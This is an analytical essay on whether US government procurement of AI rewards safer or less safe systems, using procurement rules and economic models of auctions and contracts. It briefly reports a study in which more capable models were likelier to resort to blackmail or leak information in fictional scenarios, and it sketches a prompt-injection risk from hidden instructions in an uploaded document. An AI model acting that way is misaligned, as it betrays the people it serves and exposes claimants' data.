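# Does Government Procurement of AI Favour Safer or Less Safe Systems?

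## How do governments buy AI, and which safety properties are at stake?

Public procurement is the formal process government bodies use to buy goods and services from outside suppliers. Governments have long bought office paper, bridges and aircraft this way, and they now also buy artificial intelligence (AI), from facial recognition for airports to chatbots for civil servants. The vendor may have built the underlying AI model itself or built a product on another company's model. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress.

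It is not obvious whether all this buying favours safer or less safe AI systems. A large customer can refuse to buy an unsafe product without a new law. Merve Hickok and Evanna Hu made that case in *Don’t Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights* (2024), an article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. They expected federal requirements to spread, because most vendors selling to US states and cities also hold federal contracts and design their tools with national rules in mind.

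A large customer can reward a low price, quick delivery or well-completed paperwork as easily as it can reward safety. In June 2026 the OMB (2026), the White House budget office that sets federal purchasing policy, announced a formal rewrite of the purchasing rules. Its procurement chief, Kevin Rhodes, wanted agencies judged on whether they "deliver capability faster, attract stronger competition, and get better value". Those aims are compatible with safety, but a vendor can also deliver faster by skipping a month of testing.

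### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, and expects to buy one that runs on a general-purpose language model. The agency begins by writing a statement of need, which sets out what the chatbot must do, for whom, and how well. Vendors have little reason to spend money on a safety property that the statement leaves out.

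OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the memorandum that governs most civilian AI purchases, requires agencies to assemble a team from several disciplines at this stage to list the likely risks. The team also makes a first judgment on whether the system will have "high-impact" uses, meaning that its output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as a person's rights, safety or access to public services. A high-impact label brings extra duties, which the National Law Review lists as human oversight, a way for affected people to appeal, and a pause for systems that fall short.

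An early misjudgment can remove safeguards from every later step. Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general found the department had failed to label its chatbot, VA GPT, as high-impact because its leaders had equated AI chat tools with a search engine.

Next come market research and the tender, a competition in which vendors submit offers against published requirements. OMB encourages agencies to test products beforehand in conditions close to real use. The requirements themselves come in two forms. An eligibility condition is one that an offer must meet to be considered at all, such as storing claimants' data in the United States. A scoring rule turns price and quality into a single score for ranking the offers that remain. The choice between them matters for safety. A vendor gains nothing by exceeding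 an eligibility condition, whereas a scoring rule pays for each improvement but also lets a vendor make up for weak safety with a low price. (US agencies often compare offers by written judgment instead of a formula, with much the same effect.)

Officials then evaluate the offers and award the contract. Some officials who spoke to GAO had trouble finding data scientists to help. After the award, the agency monitors the chatbot, pays for it, decides whether to renew, and writes a past-performance rating that later buyers consult. This stage, called contract management, matters more for AI than for office furniture because many agencies buy AI as a continuing service, and the vendor can change the model behind the chatbot during the contract. The staff for this work may be getting scarcer. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, describes an acquisition workforce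 losing people to retirements, buyouts and layoffs.

Some purchases don't follow this order. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies and found that vendors had sometimes introduced AI capabilities to agencies that had stated no need for AI. An agency in that position is responding to a product without a list of safety requirements to check it against.

### Price against quality

Suppose two vendors reach the final round of the chatbot tender. Vendor A bids $1.0 million, and its chatbot answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. Vendor B bids $1.3 million, and its chatbot answers 96 correctly. The agency requires at least 85 correct answers.

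Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main federal rulebook for purchasing, covers negotiated contracts. The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 15 describes several ways to choose:

- **Lowest price technically acceptable.** Vendor A wins. Both offers clear the minimum, and B's six extra correct answers count for nothing.
- **Tradeoff**, which most people mean by "best value". Officials may pick B if they can justify the extra $300,000. If claimants ask 200,000 questions a year and the test is a fair sample of them, B gives 12,000 fewer wrong answers in the first year, at $25 for each error avoided.
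- **Highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price.** Vendor B wins unless its price is unreasonable.

Awarding contracts on lowest price may threaten safety, and US rules already discourage it for much of what AI buyers want. Civilian agencies must avoid it as far as practicable when they buy mainly information technology or cybersecurity services, and may use it only where they would gain little or nothing from quality above the minimum. The Defense Department has its own restrictions. Price can still outweigh quality in other ways. Some vendors have offered AI to the US government for $1, a deal that Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* called "a false bargain". A more careful competitor cannot compete on cost with a $1 price, and the agency has almost no payment to withhold if the service disappoints.

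### The routes into government

How much an agency can demand depends heavily on the legal route it uses to buy. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, set out the main routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, March 2026).

The most common route is FAR Part 12, which covers commercial products, meaning those that companies already sell to the public. Its premise is that the government should buy like any other customer. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 12, agencies take commercial software on the vendor's customary licence if that licence complies with federal law and meets the government's needs. They generally may not require technical information that the vendor does not customarily give the public. As far as practicable, they let the vendor use its own quality checks before delivery. This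 reliance predates the overhaul, since the codified *Part 12* (2026) also has officials accept the vendor's quality system in place of government testing before delivery. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation concludes that the route is "structurally ill-suited" to making companies disclose how they trained their models.

Under Part 12, the contract starts with the vendor's usage limits, its own restrictions on what customers may do with its AI. This helps preserve whatever protection against misuse those limits provide. But the agency also starts without audit rights or test records that could show how reliable the product is, and Tillipman considers this second effect more consequential. The parties can agree to add these, but the vendor may refuse or charge for them.

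An agency can also order from a framework contract, which sets the terms, and often the prices, of later orders. The best-known American example is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved vendors run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer. Under the overhauled rules, agencies must consider existing government-wide contracts before starting a new commercial purchase. An agency that orders from the GSA catalogue accepts GSA's terms and has little authority to change them, so how well GSA negotiates can determine how well many agencies are protected.

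States also adopt contracts that another state has negotiated. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), warn that this locks many jurisdictions into the same terms. In the AI contracts they analysed from California, Florida and Utah, 77% of provisions were boilerplate, 3.0% dealt with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Counting clauses is a rough guide, since one strict clause can have more effect than twenty vague ones, but the counts suggest that copying contracts would spread little AI-specific text.

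Agencies get some AI without buying it separately. For example, a software company adds an assistant to an office package that an agency already licenses, and the existing agreement covers the new feature. To change the AI terms, the agency would have to renegotiate the whole agreement. OMB's 2025 memorandum also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, if they have substantial uses apart from AI.

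Two routes give the agency more freedom to set terms. In a negotiated purchase under Part 15, it can write its own terms on testing, data and disclosure, but the process is slow and agencies often avoid it for AI. Other Transaction agreements are not governed by the FAR. Congress allows certain agencies to use them for research, prototypes and some production, and the agency and vendor negotiate nearly all the terms. The Defense Department used them in 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. An agency can use that freedom to require strict safety testing or to remove a vendor's usage limits.

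The rules are still changing. The law firm Wiley notes in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* that the government did not formally propose the new Parts 12 and 15 until September 2026, by which time nearly all federal agencies had adopted the interim text.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Buyers and vendors use the word "safety" for at least four properties of an AI system.

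*Reliability for the people affected* means that a system gives correct results about the people it affects. In 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for a theft in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, because commercial facial recognition software had matched him to surveillance footage. He spent a week in jail. In the Netherlands, tax authorities relied on an algorithm's risk indicators when they wrongly demanded childcare money back from tens of thousands of families. Hickok and Hu, who recount both cases, point out that Reid was neither the buyer nor the user of the software. A buyer's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a system is reliable for the people it affects.

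*Security* means that outsiders cannot steal data from the system, tamper with the system or shut it down. Government buyers already have established security practices. For example, the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, in effect since February 2026, requires contracting officers to evaluate supply-chain risk when they buy information technology for certain sensitive systems.

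*Resistance to misuse* means that people with access to the system cannot easily use it to cause harm. Buyers and vendors disagree most about this property, because the user in question may be the government. A vendor may consider a ban on mass surveillance a safety feature, but an official may see it as a defect in a product the agency has paid for. Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute of this kind in early 2026.

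*Behaviour that stays within intended bounds* means the system does what its developers and users intend, and takes no steps they did not authorise. This property matters more for a chatbot that can change records or send letters than for one that only answers questions.

A purchase can improve one of these properties and damage another. Suppose the benefits agency scores offers mainly on correct answers. One vendor raises its score by connecting the chatbot to claimants' files, so that it can tell a claimant when his own review is due instead of giving only the general rule. This makes the chatbot more reliable but less secure, because a hostile instruction hidden in an uploaded document might now lead it to disclose someone else's file. If the vendor also lets the chatbot update bank details, a misunderstanding can stop a payment, so behaviour within bounds starts to matter too.

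A strict filter against misuse can also cause problems. It might block any question about unreported income because such questions resemble requests for help with fraud. A woman who forgot to declare a week's wages and wants to correct the mistake would then get no answer.

### How a purchase changes the market

Purchasing rules can affect safety by influencing which existing vendor wins (selection), how vendors change their products to win (adaptation), and which firms join or leave the market (entry and exit).

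These effects can conflict. If the agency demands an expensive security certificate, it will probably choose a more secure chatbot from the offers it receives, and some vendors will improve their security to qualify. But a small firm with the most accurate chatbot may not bid because the certificate would cost more than the contract is worth. Hickok and Hu doubt that successful businesses would abandon such a large market. Their view is plausible for big vendors but less so for small ones.

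Governments are also limited in how far they can adapt a product built on a general-purpose model. Hickok and Hu put US federal AI budgets for 2023 at about $3.6 billion, half of it for defence. GAO cites more than $250 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024. The figures measure different things in different years, but the gap suggests that government buyers will find it easier to change the product around a model than the model itself.

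Three ideas from economics help explain when these effects go wrong. The first is *adverse selection*, in which a buyer who cannot tell better suppliers from worse ones tends to attract the worse ones. A vendor that spends heavily on testing has to charge more. If the agency cannot see the difference, the vendor that skipped the tests wins on price, and careful firms may eventually stop bidding.

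*Moral hazard* arises after the award, when the vendor has an incentive to take less care because the buyer cannot see or penalise the lapse. The vendor might move the benefits chatbot to a cheaper model, or stop checking the chatbot's answers when the benefit rules change.

The remedy for either problem often depends on whether a property is *verifiable*, meaning that someone can show it to a court or an auditor, so that a contract can tie payment or penalties to it. A caseworker may be quite sure that the chatbot has been giving worse advice since the spring, yet be unable to verify it because there is no agreed measure that would justify withholding a payment. Downtime is easy to verify, but it is far harder to verify that a chatbot will stay within bounds in situations nobody has tried. A contract that pays only for what the agency can prove will tend to leave that property out.

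## Can a tender pick the safer system when safety is hard to see?

How far a tender can favour safety depends on what the buyer can check before signing. Economists have modelled purchases where quality is verifiable, like the benefits chatbot's share of correct answers, and purchases where the buyer cannot see it, as may be true of whether a system stays within its intended bounds. The two kinds of model support nearly opposite advice about price competition.

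### Paying for safety that a test can measure

Yeon-Koo Che's *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993) gives the standard model of tenders in which quality can be verified. The buyer first announces a scoring rule, and each vendor then offers a price p and a quality q, which here stands for measured safety. An offer scores s(q) − p, so the function s sets the reward for quality. In a simple version, quality q is worth V(q) to the buyer and costs the vendor θq to supply. Only the vendor knows its own θ, the cost of one unit of quality.

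The obvious choice is to set s equal to V. Each vendor would then add safety until one more unit cost as much as it was worth to the buyer, which is the efficient amount. Che found that a buyer who wants to keep as much of the gain as possible should pay less than that. The best rule has the slope

s′(q) = V′(q) − F(θ)/f(θ)

where θ is the unit cost of the vendor that would choose quality q, F(θ) is the share of vendors with unit costs no higher than θ, and f(θ) is the density of vendors at exactly that cost.

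The subtracted term accounts for the profits of stronger vendors. A vendor with low costs earns a profit equal to its advantage over its closest rival, and this advantage grows with the quality the rival would supply. If the buyer pays less for quality, the weaker vendor offers less of it, and the stronger vendor can't charge as much for beating that offer. F(θ) measures how many stronger vendors the buyer saves money on, and f(θ) measures how many vendors supply less quality as a result.

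Suppose V(q) = 12√q and unit costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The efficient quality is 36 units from a vendor with a unit cost of 1, 16 units at a cost of 1.5, and 9 units at a cost of 2. Under Che's rule, these vendors offer 36, 9 and 4 units. If a vendor with a cost of 1 competes against one with a cost of 1.5, and the winner only has to match the loser's score, the winner delivers 36 units under either rule. However, Che's rule cuts its profit from 12 to 9, and the buyer gains the 3. If both vendors have a cost of 1.5, Che's rule gives the buyer 9 units of safety instead of 16 and leaves it 1.5 worse off.

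So even a buyer with perfect tests has a reason to reward safety less than it values it. This doesn't reduce the safety of the very best vendor's system, so the loss comes in tenders where only middling vendors bid. V is also the buyer's own valuation, which can leave out harm to other people. The police force whose facial recognition software led to Randal Reid's arrest did not suffer the harm of his week in jail. A tender reflects such harms only if officials decide to count them, and even then Che's discount lowers the reward for safety.

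A buyer that announces a rule different from its real preferences must also follow that rule when it would have preferred a losing offer. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) points out that this is easier for public buyers than for private ones, because procurement law usually binds public buyers to the published call for tender.

### Minimum standards, hidden weights and bargaining

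An agency could instead set a minimum level of safety and take the lowest price. Asker and Cantillon proved that a buyer always does better on average with a scoring rule that reflects its true preferences than with this approach. Their model is more general than Che's because vendors can differ in several kinds of cost.

When a tender sets a minimum quality, vendors only have to meet it to be eligible, so none supplies more than it requires. Under a scoring rule, each vendor chooses the quality that makes its bid most competitive. On average, competition gives the buyer the most that the runner-up could have offered, and the runner-up can offer more when it chooses its own quality than when the buyer fixes it in advance.

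If the agency in the example above sets the minimum at 16 units, it gains 32, 24 or 16 when the losing vendor's unit cost is 1, 1.5 or 2. Scoring offers at their true worth would give it 36, 24 or 18 in the same three cases.

A safety official might still prefer the minimum, because every winner then delivers 16 units, whereas scoring gets 36 from the most efficient vendor but only 9 from the least efficient. This preference is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the scoring rule already includes everything the buyer cares about. If harm rises sharply below some level of safety, the score should fall sharply there too, but few agencies could write such a rule with confidence. A reasonable alternative is to make that level a condition of eligibility and score improvements above it.

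Keeping the scoring weights secret does not help the buyer. Vendors then know that the buyer cares about quality but not how much, which Asker and Cantillon call a beauty contest. The buyer can do as well as with a published scoring rule if the auction is open and has many rounds, but it does worse in a sealed second-price contest because vendors have to guess how much quality to offer. American agencies that compare offers by written judgment run some of this risk if they are vague about how much safety matters.

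Negotiation is the usual alternative for complicated purchases, and the Defense Department used it for its 2025 agreements with four AI companies. *Procurement when price and quality matter* (Asker and Cantillon, 2010) simulated negotiation with two vendors who had private information about both their fixed costs and their costs of quality. It then computed how much a buyer could gain by moving from a simple efficient auction to the best possible mechanism. A well-designed scoring auction captured more than two thirds of that gain on average, but less than 20% in some settings.

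Bargaining with one vendor at a time, without being able to return to a vendor after talks failed, usually left the buyer worse off than the efficient auction. This kind of bargaining did well mainly where vendors' fixed costs were nearly the same, or where vendors with high fixed costs also tended to have high costs of quality. The buyer did much better when it could go back to one vendor with a final offer. An agency may therefore lose little by negotiating if it keeps several AI companies under consideration, but it stands to lose more if it has settled on one before talks begin.

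### A scored tender, with and without proof

European Union directives of 2004 required public buyers to publish the weight of each criterion when they judge bids on more than price. The published formula is often cruder than Che's. Suppose Vendor A asks $40,000 and scores 90 out of 100 on a set of safety tests, while Vendor B asks $30,000 and scores 60. The price score is 100 times the lowest price divided by the vendor's price, so B gets 100 and A gets 75.

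If price has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A's total is 75w + 90(1 − w), or 90 − 15w. B's total is 100w + 60(1 − w), or 60 + 40w. B wins if w exceeds 30/55, which is about 55%.

Even if everyone is honest, a losing bid can change which of the other vendors wins under this formula. At a price weight of 60%, B beats A by 84 points to 81. Suppose a third vendor then offers a system with a safety score of 10 for $20,000. This lowers the price scores of both A and B, and A now wins with 66 points against 64 for each of the others, though neither A nor B has changed its offer. The agency could avoid this by putting a dollar value on each point of safety. A charges $10,000 more than B for 30 more points, so the agency should choose A if it values a point at more than about $333.

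If nobody checks the safety scores, B can claim a score of 90. Its total is then 90 + 10w against A's 90 − 15w, so B wins at any positive price weight. An agency that cut the weight on price from 60% to 10% to favour safety would still buy the less safe system. A would have spent money on safety and lost, which gives it a reason not to spend that money next time.

### When careful and careless vendors look alike

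In the tender above, B wins by lying. *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (Manelli and Vincent, 1995) studies adverse selection in a purchase where the buyer asks only for prices, so nobody needs to lie, and better quality costs more to supply. An earlier version of the paper concluded that giving the contract to the lowest bidder under these conditions typically gets the buyer the lowest quality on offer.

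In a simple example, two vendors bid to supply an agency with a chatbot, and each is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful vendor spends 8 to supply a system worth 14 to the agency, while a careless vendor spends 5 on a system worth 6. The careful vendor might have tested more thoroughly whether its chatbot takes unauthorised actions, but the agency cannot observe how thoroughly either vendor has tested.

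The agency runs a second-price tender, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. A vendor can't do better than to bid its own cost.

| The two bidders | Chance | Winner | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 1/4 | Careful | 8 | 6 |
| One of each | 1/2 | Careless | 8 | −2 |
| Both careless | 1/4 | Careless | 5 | 1 |

The tender picks a careful vendor a quarter of the time, and the agency gains 0.75 on average. If the agency instead chose one vendor at random and offered it a price of 8, the vendor would accept whether or not it was careful. The agency would get a careful vendor half the time and a system worth 10 on average, for an average gain of 2.

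No price would attract only careful vendors. Any payment that covers a careful vendor's cost of 8 leaves a careless one with a profit of at least 3, so a careless vendor can always imitate a careful one. Using prices alone, the agency can at most stop favouring the careless vendor. Manelli and Vincent found that the best method is often to do this by approaching potential suppliers in some order and making each a take-it-or-leave-it offer until one accepts.

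More competition makes the selection worse. A careful vendor wins only if every other bidder is careful, which happens one time in 8 with three bidders and one time in 32 with five. The agency's gain varies with the number of bidders, because more bidders also lower the price, but it never rises above 1. The White House budget office wants its purchasing reforms to attract stronger competition, but having more bidders is a doubtful sign of success when buyers cannot see a property such as safety.

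If a reliable test let the agency tell the two types apart and pay each its cost, the agency would buy from a careful vendor whenever one turned up and would gain 4.75 on average. That is 2.75 more than it gains from the random offer, so the test would be worth buying at any price below 2.75 per purchase. A later section examines the evidence on whether public buyers can get such tests for AI.

### Price floors and forbidden bids

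A pure lottery gives up all the benefits of price competition, and most purchases are less extreme than the example. *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2022) sets out what a buyer should do in these intermediate cases. Its design, called a lowball lottery auction, is a second-price tender with a published floor price below which nobody may bid. If several vendors bid exactly the floor price, the buyer draws the winner at random and pays that price.

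Public buyers commonly reject suspiciously cheap offers. Under a price floor, a cheap vendor instead stays in the competition but gains nothing by bidding below the floor. A company offering its AI to the government for $1 would enter the draw at the floor price, along with everyone else who had bid at or below it.

Whether a floor helps depends on how the value of a system changes with its cost. Let v(c) be the worth to the buyer of a system from a vendor whose cost is c. What the buyer can expect to keep from such a purchase is

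w(c) = v(c) − c − F(c)/f(c)

The last term, like the correction in Che's rule, accounts for the extra profit that lower-cost vendors keep when the buyer chooses higher-cost ones more often. If w falls as cost rises, extra quality is not worth its price and an ordinary auction is best. If w rises with cost across the whole range, the buyer should choose at random. A floor is best when w rises at first and then falls, with the cheapest vendors being the worst.

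In one of their examples, two vendors have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and v(c) = 4c − 2c². Moving from the cheapest vendor to a slightly more expensive one brings a large improvement, and the improvements shrink from there. With a price floor of p, the buyer's expected gain is 1/3 + p³(1 − p)/3. This is 0.33 both with no floor and with a floor of 1, which makes the tender a pure lottery. The gain peaks at about 0.37 with a floor of 0.75, when both vendors bid the floor in 9 out of 16 tenders.

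The best floor does not depend on the number of bidders, and with the floor in place, extra bidders help the buyer again. A buyer who also counts the vendors' profits as a gain to society should set a higher floor, and in the example would use the pure lottery.

Lopomo and colleagues used Italian government contracts, which had gone to the lowest bidder, to see how much money might be at stake. They had an estimate of the bidders' costs, and they measured quality by the winners' delays and cost overruns. They did not know how strongly low cost was associated with poor performance, so they tried every strength from 0 to 1. At 0, an ordinary auction was already best. The floor raised the buyer's gain by roughly 2.5% at about 0.5, and by 15% at 1. They present the exercise as an illustration of their method, not as policy advice. Delays and overruns are also easier to see than the safety of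 an AI system, though only after the award.

Quality can improve fastest at the expensive end. In an example from *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2026), two vendors have costs between 0 and 1, and a system that costs c breaks down at a rate of 1.3 − c per unit of time. Raising the cost from 0 to 0.1 extends the system's expected life from 0.77 to 0.83 units of time, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 extends it from 2.5 to 3.3.

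The best design here lets vendors bid anything up to 0.346, or exactly 1, but nothing in between. A price floor does not help. Vendors with low costs still compete on price, while those whose costs fall in the gap bid 1. If both vendors bid 1, the buyer draws lots, which gives the most reliable systems a better chance than they would have if the lowest bid won. The buyer gains 0.448 on average, compared with 0.413 in an ordinary second-price tender and 0.394 with a random choice.

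The gap gives vendors whose costs fall inside it a reason to bid below cost. A vendor with a cost of 0.6 could bid 0.34, beat a rival who had bid 1, and collect the second-lowest bid of 1. Zhang therefore cuts the winner's payment in that situation to 0.673, which is just low enough that no vendor in the gap gains by doing this.

The example looks more like AI safety than the floor does if the last and most expensive rounds of testing are the ones that catch the rare, serious failures. But an agency would have to know how safety varies with cost across the whole market precisely enough to choose 0.346. It will hardly know that if it can't see how safe any one system is.

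Another difficulty is that a lottery may change which vendors enter. Lopomo and colleagues leave entry out of their model, along with collusion between bidders. In the example with careful and careless vendors, a careless vendor would make a profit of 3 at the guaranteed price of 8 and a careful one would make nothing, so careless vendors have more reason to enter. If they made up three quarters of the bidders, a randomly chosen vendor's system would be worth 8 on average, and the agency would gain nothing. The ordinary tender would then do slightly better, with a gain of about 0.19. A lottery therefore needs some check on who may enter, which again requires the agency to observe something about safety.

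### Does a safer AI system cost more to supply?

All of these remedies depend on better vendors having higher costs. If careful and careless vendors in the example both had costs of 5, the tender would choose between them at random at a price of 5, and the agency would gain 5 on average. A price floor of 8 would make the agency overpay by 3. If careful vendors were cheaper, the ordinary tender would pick a careful vendor three times out of four.

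Some safeguards do add to running costs. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", for example, are separate filters that check conversations with its Claude models for attempts to get dangerous help. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. If computing makes up half of a vendor's costs, a safeguard like that adds about 12% to the lowest price the vendor can afford to bid.

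The extra computing required then fell quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a system that needs one fortieth of the computing of the paper's baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. A buyer who had based a price floor on the 23.7% figure would soon have been overpaying.

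Safety can also lower a vendor's quality score. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the loss of ability that safety training sometimes causes. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training. In a tender scored on correct answers, a model with this drop loses points, just as a more expensive model loses points on price.

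The safety tax seems to depend a good deal on the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites findings of such losses going back to 2021 and a growing number of attempts to reduce them. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the damage to training a model to imitate whole answers that it would not have written itself, which disturbs its general reasoning as well as its handling of dangerous requests. The paper's remedy trains the model on its own answers and concentrates the changes on the passages that determine whether an answer is safe. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

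This evidence has a selection effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) observes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to add and does little harm to the system's abilities. The safeguards already on the market are therefore probably of this kind, and an agency that wants more than the market standard may find that the next improvement costs much more.

Cost matters less if the more capable system is also the safer one, because an agency that scores offers on capability would also get safety. More capable systems are more reliable almost by definition, since a chatbot that answers more benefit questions correctly is more reliable for claimants. The studies disagree on whether more capable systems also have other safety properties.

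*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, found that models better at following instructions also tended to act more safely, especially among proprietary models. It excluded runs in which the agent failed the task, so the result does not measure reliability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used rating of general ability. In the biological-risk tests of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the most capable models often had lower safety scores.

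Among newer models, the more capable ones are not always better at avoiding harm. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests whether models can apply abstract human rights to the circumstances of particular people. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable of the 15 models, but it was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi-K2.6, which scored more than a point lower on capability.

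*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for a buyer, based on several tests of about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more knowledge tended to complete more customer-service tasks in a simulated shop (rank correlation 0.60), but they were also more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (the correlation between knowledge and safe conduct was −0.44). The models are now old and the sample is small. Still, an agency that had scored those models on knowledge would have bought better service but, on this measure, less safe behaviour.

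The auction models are about what vendors spend, which none of these studies measured. In a tender, a vendor's lowest acceptable bid depends on the costs it would avoid by losing. A developer that sells the same model to millions of consumers has already paid for the model's safety training, and another government contract does not add to that cost. But a vendor that loses does avoid the cost of testing the chatbot on real claimants' questions, or of paying staff to review its mistakes. Price competition is therefore more likely to reduce this contract-specific testing and review than the safety of the underlying model.

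Which vendor is cheaper may also depend on the level of safety the agency asks for. *Procurement with specialized firms* (Boone and Schottmüller, 2011) analyses markets in which some firms are cheaper at low quality and more expensive at high quality. A small company that puts a simple interface on someone else's model may be such a firm. It can underbid a large contractor on a basic chatbot, but it might have to build a testing department from nothing to meet a demanding standard that the contractor already meets for other customers. If so, the contractor would have the advantage under the higher standard.

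## Does a contract keep a vendor careful after it has won?

Even if an agency buys the safest system on offer, that system may not last long. The vendor may replace the model a few months into the contract. The agency may connect a chatbot to claimants' records, or let caseworkers draft refusal letters with it, a use nobody tested. The Food and Drug Administration's staff chatbot, Elsa, used Anthropic's Claude until the agency began moving it to Google's Gemini in 2026, as Alder reported in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). The agency would need to check again, with Gemini, anything it had learned about Elsa's reliability with Claude.

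A vendor that runs the model on its own servers keeps much control over it. Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control of its cloud and safety systems may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the written limits Anthropic had asked for. That control can help prevent misuse, but it also means that whether the model stays reliable, secure and within bounds depends on work the vendor does after the award, when no competitor is bidding against it. Economists have studied how contracts can keep vendors doing that work.

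### Rewards for what the agency can measure

An agency could pay the chatbot's vendor a bonus for correct answers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how such a bonus can backfire when a worker or contractor has several tasks and the buyer can measure only some of them. Its first example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would draw teachers away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

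Suppose the vendor has one measured task, getting test questions right, and one unmeasured task, looking for rare failures. If the measure is exact, the best reward for each extra unit of measured effort is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is what one more unit of measured effort is worth to the buyer, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured effort. C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the contractor's costs, is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces.

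For example, suppose an extra hour spent on accuracy is worth $100 to the agency but takes half an hour from the search for rare failures, which is worth $150 an hour. The best reward is then $100 − $75, or $25. If the search were worth more than $200 an hour, the formula would give a negative number, and the agency would do better to offer no bonus. An unreliable measure lowers the best reward further if the vendor dislikes risk. But some tasks help each other. If keeping a log of wrong answers also makes unauthorised actions easier to spot, the agency should pay more for accuracy than accuracy alone is worth.

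Holmstrom and Milgrom used an extreme case to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure the finishing date but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done without it is worthless. If the builder finds an hour of either kind of effort equally tiring, any bonus for speed leads them to put all their effort into speed. The best contract is therefore a flat fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

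This result assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks. This is more plausible for a conscientious engineer than for a company trying to cut costs. Such a company might neglect both accuracy and the search for rare failures if it were paid a flat fee.

Their paper also suggests a remedy that depends less on goodwill: putting the measurable and unmeasurable tasks in separate jobs. The agency could pay the chatbot's vendor partly by results and pay another firm a flat fee to look for failures that the test misses. The second firm would have no bonus to gain by neglecting the search.

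### Savings that break no rule

A vendor can also lower quality without missing any target. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself rather than hire a contractor, using prisons as their main example. A private prison might save money by hiring fewer or cheaper guards, and the contract might be too vague to forbid it. The government could then see that the prison had become worse but could not prove it in court.

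In their model, the contractor spends e looking for savings. This lowers its running costs by c(e) but lowers the value of the service by b(e). The efficient amount of spending is where one more dollar saves a dollar plus the value of the quality lost:

c′(e) = 1 + b′(e)

The contractor does not bear the loss of quality, so it continues until c′(e) = 1.

Suppose that when the vendor spends e on finding savings, it saves c(e) = 4√e and the agency loses b(e) = e in quality, all in units of $100,000. The vendor gains most by spending $400,000 to save $800,000, perhaps by moving the chatbot to a cheaper model and cutting the staff who review its answers. It gains $400,000, but the agency loses $400,000 in quality, so together they gain nothing. If the vendor had spent only $100,000, it would have saved $400,000 and the agency would have lost $100,000 in quality, for a joint gain of $200,000.

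Public employees have less reason to look for such a cut, because they would need the agency's approval to make it and would get only part of the benefit. They also have less reason to look for improvements, because the agency can often use an employee's idea without the employee, whereas a contractor can bargain for half the value of its idea. Hart and colleagues therefore concluded that private provision is generally cheaper but can be better or worse in quality.

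Hart and colleagues' model fits AI imperfectly, because it assumes that the contractor has no other customers. An AI developer has many, and they would complain if its main AI system got worse, so cost-cutting, like price competition, mainly threatens the work it does for a single contract. The model also assumes that the damage from cutting costs never exceeds the savings. Hart and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as a prison that does not train its guards, and cutting safety testing could easily be another.

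Few agencies could build a leading AI model themselves, so running the whole service in-house is rarely an option. An agency can still keep control of particular decisions, for instance through a contract that requires its approval before the vendor changes the chatbot's model. Waiting for approval can delay harmful cost-cutting, but it can also delay an urgent security fix.

### Fixed prices and frequent changes

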